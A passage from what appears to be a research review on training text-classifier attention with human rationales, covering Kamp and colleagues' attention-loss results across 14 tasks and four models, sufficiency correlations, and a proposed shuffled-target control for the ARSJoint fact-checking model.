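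The full method gave the best accuracy on the generated scenes, but its explanations agreed less with the human marks than the untreated model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29. Across millions of individual predictions, more plausible explanations went with more correct answers only when the explanations were also faithful, as measured by erasure tests. When a highly faithful explanation was as plausible as possible, the answer was right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 12.5 per cent when it was as implausible as possible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. These are correlations, so they do not show that better explanations caused the correct answers.

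### Gains that vary by task and model

In their study of sufficiency, Kamp and colleagues tested attention training more widely. They turned six datasets into 14 tasks, including detecting arguments, detecting hate speech and finding names of people or places, and fine-tuned four models of similar size three times on each. They applied a binary cross-entropy loss to last-layer attention. This loss has the form of D(yʳ‖α), one half of ARSJoint's coupling loss, but with fixed human marks in place of the predicted rationale.

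| Model | Tasks with higher F1 | Unchanged to two decimals | Lower F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Pythia | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The loss helped in about half of the 56 combinations. Many of the gains were around 1 per cent, and with three runs each, some are probably due to chance. BERT's clearest gain was in detecting arguments on topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14 per cent, from 0.69 to about 0.79, compared with only 1 per cent on familiar topics. Pythia's F1 fell by 7 per cent on both kinds of topic. Kamp and colleagues did not train on random tokens, so BERT's improvement on new topics could come from the rationales or from regularisation.

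Herrewijnen and colleagues had expected sufficiency to predict where the loss would help. If a model can predict the label from the rationale alone, the rationale is informative, and directing attention to it should help. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency scores and improvement was −0.49. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so the correlation was in the expected direction, but with only six datasets it was far from significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed a weak correlation or none.

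The results for individual texts did not support the idea either. On new-topic argument detection, BERT with the attention loss correctly classified 95 per cent of the texts with the highest sufficiency scores, but only 33 per cent of those with the lowest. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite, but part of the pattern follows from how they calculated sufficiency. They used the probability of the correct label, so a score above 0.5 is possible only if that label's probability on the full text is above 0.5, which in a two-class task means the model is right. A score below −0.5 likewise means it is wrong.

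### The missing control for ARSJoint

Zhang and colleagues compared ARSJoint only with a version that had no coupling loss. The 2.7-point improvement in Selection+Label F1 with BioBERT could therefore come from agreement between attention and evidence, from the changed loss weights, or from a regularising effect that any target would have produced. The last possibility is serious because the conditions favour overfitting. ARSJoint fine-tunes a large encoder on 809 claims, and its published settings list a dropout rate of zero. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a standard protection against overfitting, so a model without it may gain more from another regulariser.

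The lack of a clear gain with RoBERTa doesn't settle the matter, because either a general regularising effect or better use of the evidence might be expected to help both encoders. Kamp and colleagues' results show how much the effect of an attention loss can differ between models, even with the same data and rationales.

A suitable control would move the rationale module's outputs to the wrong sentences before computing the coupling loss. For the abstract about vitamin D and flu, the outputs (0.05, 0.30, 0.90, 0.80) could become (0.90, 0.80, 0.05, 0.30), which favours the background and the trial description over the two sentences with the findings. The target keeps the same total and entropy, and only the positions of its values change. The coupling loss should treat both the real and the rearranged target as constants. Otherwise the rearranged target would also train the rationale module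 to select the wrong sentences, and that alone would lower its scores.

If the model improved just as much with rearranged targets, agreement with the evidence could not be the cause. If it improved only with the real targets, the position of the evidence would matter for F1, but the attention might still not be more faithful. For example, training with human rationales raised BERT's F1 on clean reviews, but the reversed reviews showed that it still relied on punctuation.

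A planted cue would also be a harder test for a predicted rationale than for a human one. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiment, the human marks stayed on the words that expressed sentiment, however strongly the punctuation predicted the label. A rationale module learns from the same data as the rest of the model, so it could learn the cue too. Human rationale labels would discourage ARSJoint's module from selecting a sentence just because it contained the cue, but a system like A2R learns its rationales from class labels alone, which wouldn't discourage this. Its attention and selections could both focus on the cue, and a coupling loss would be low because they agreed.
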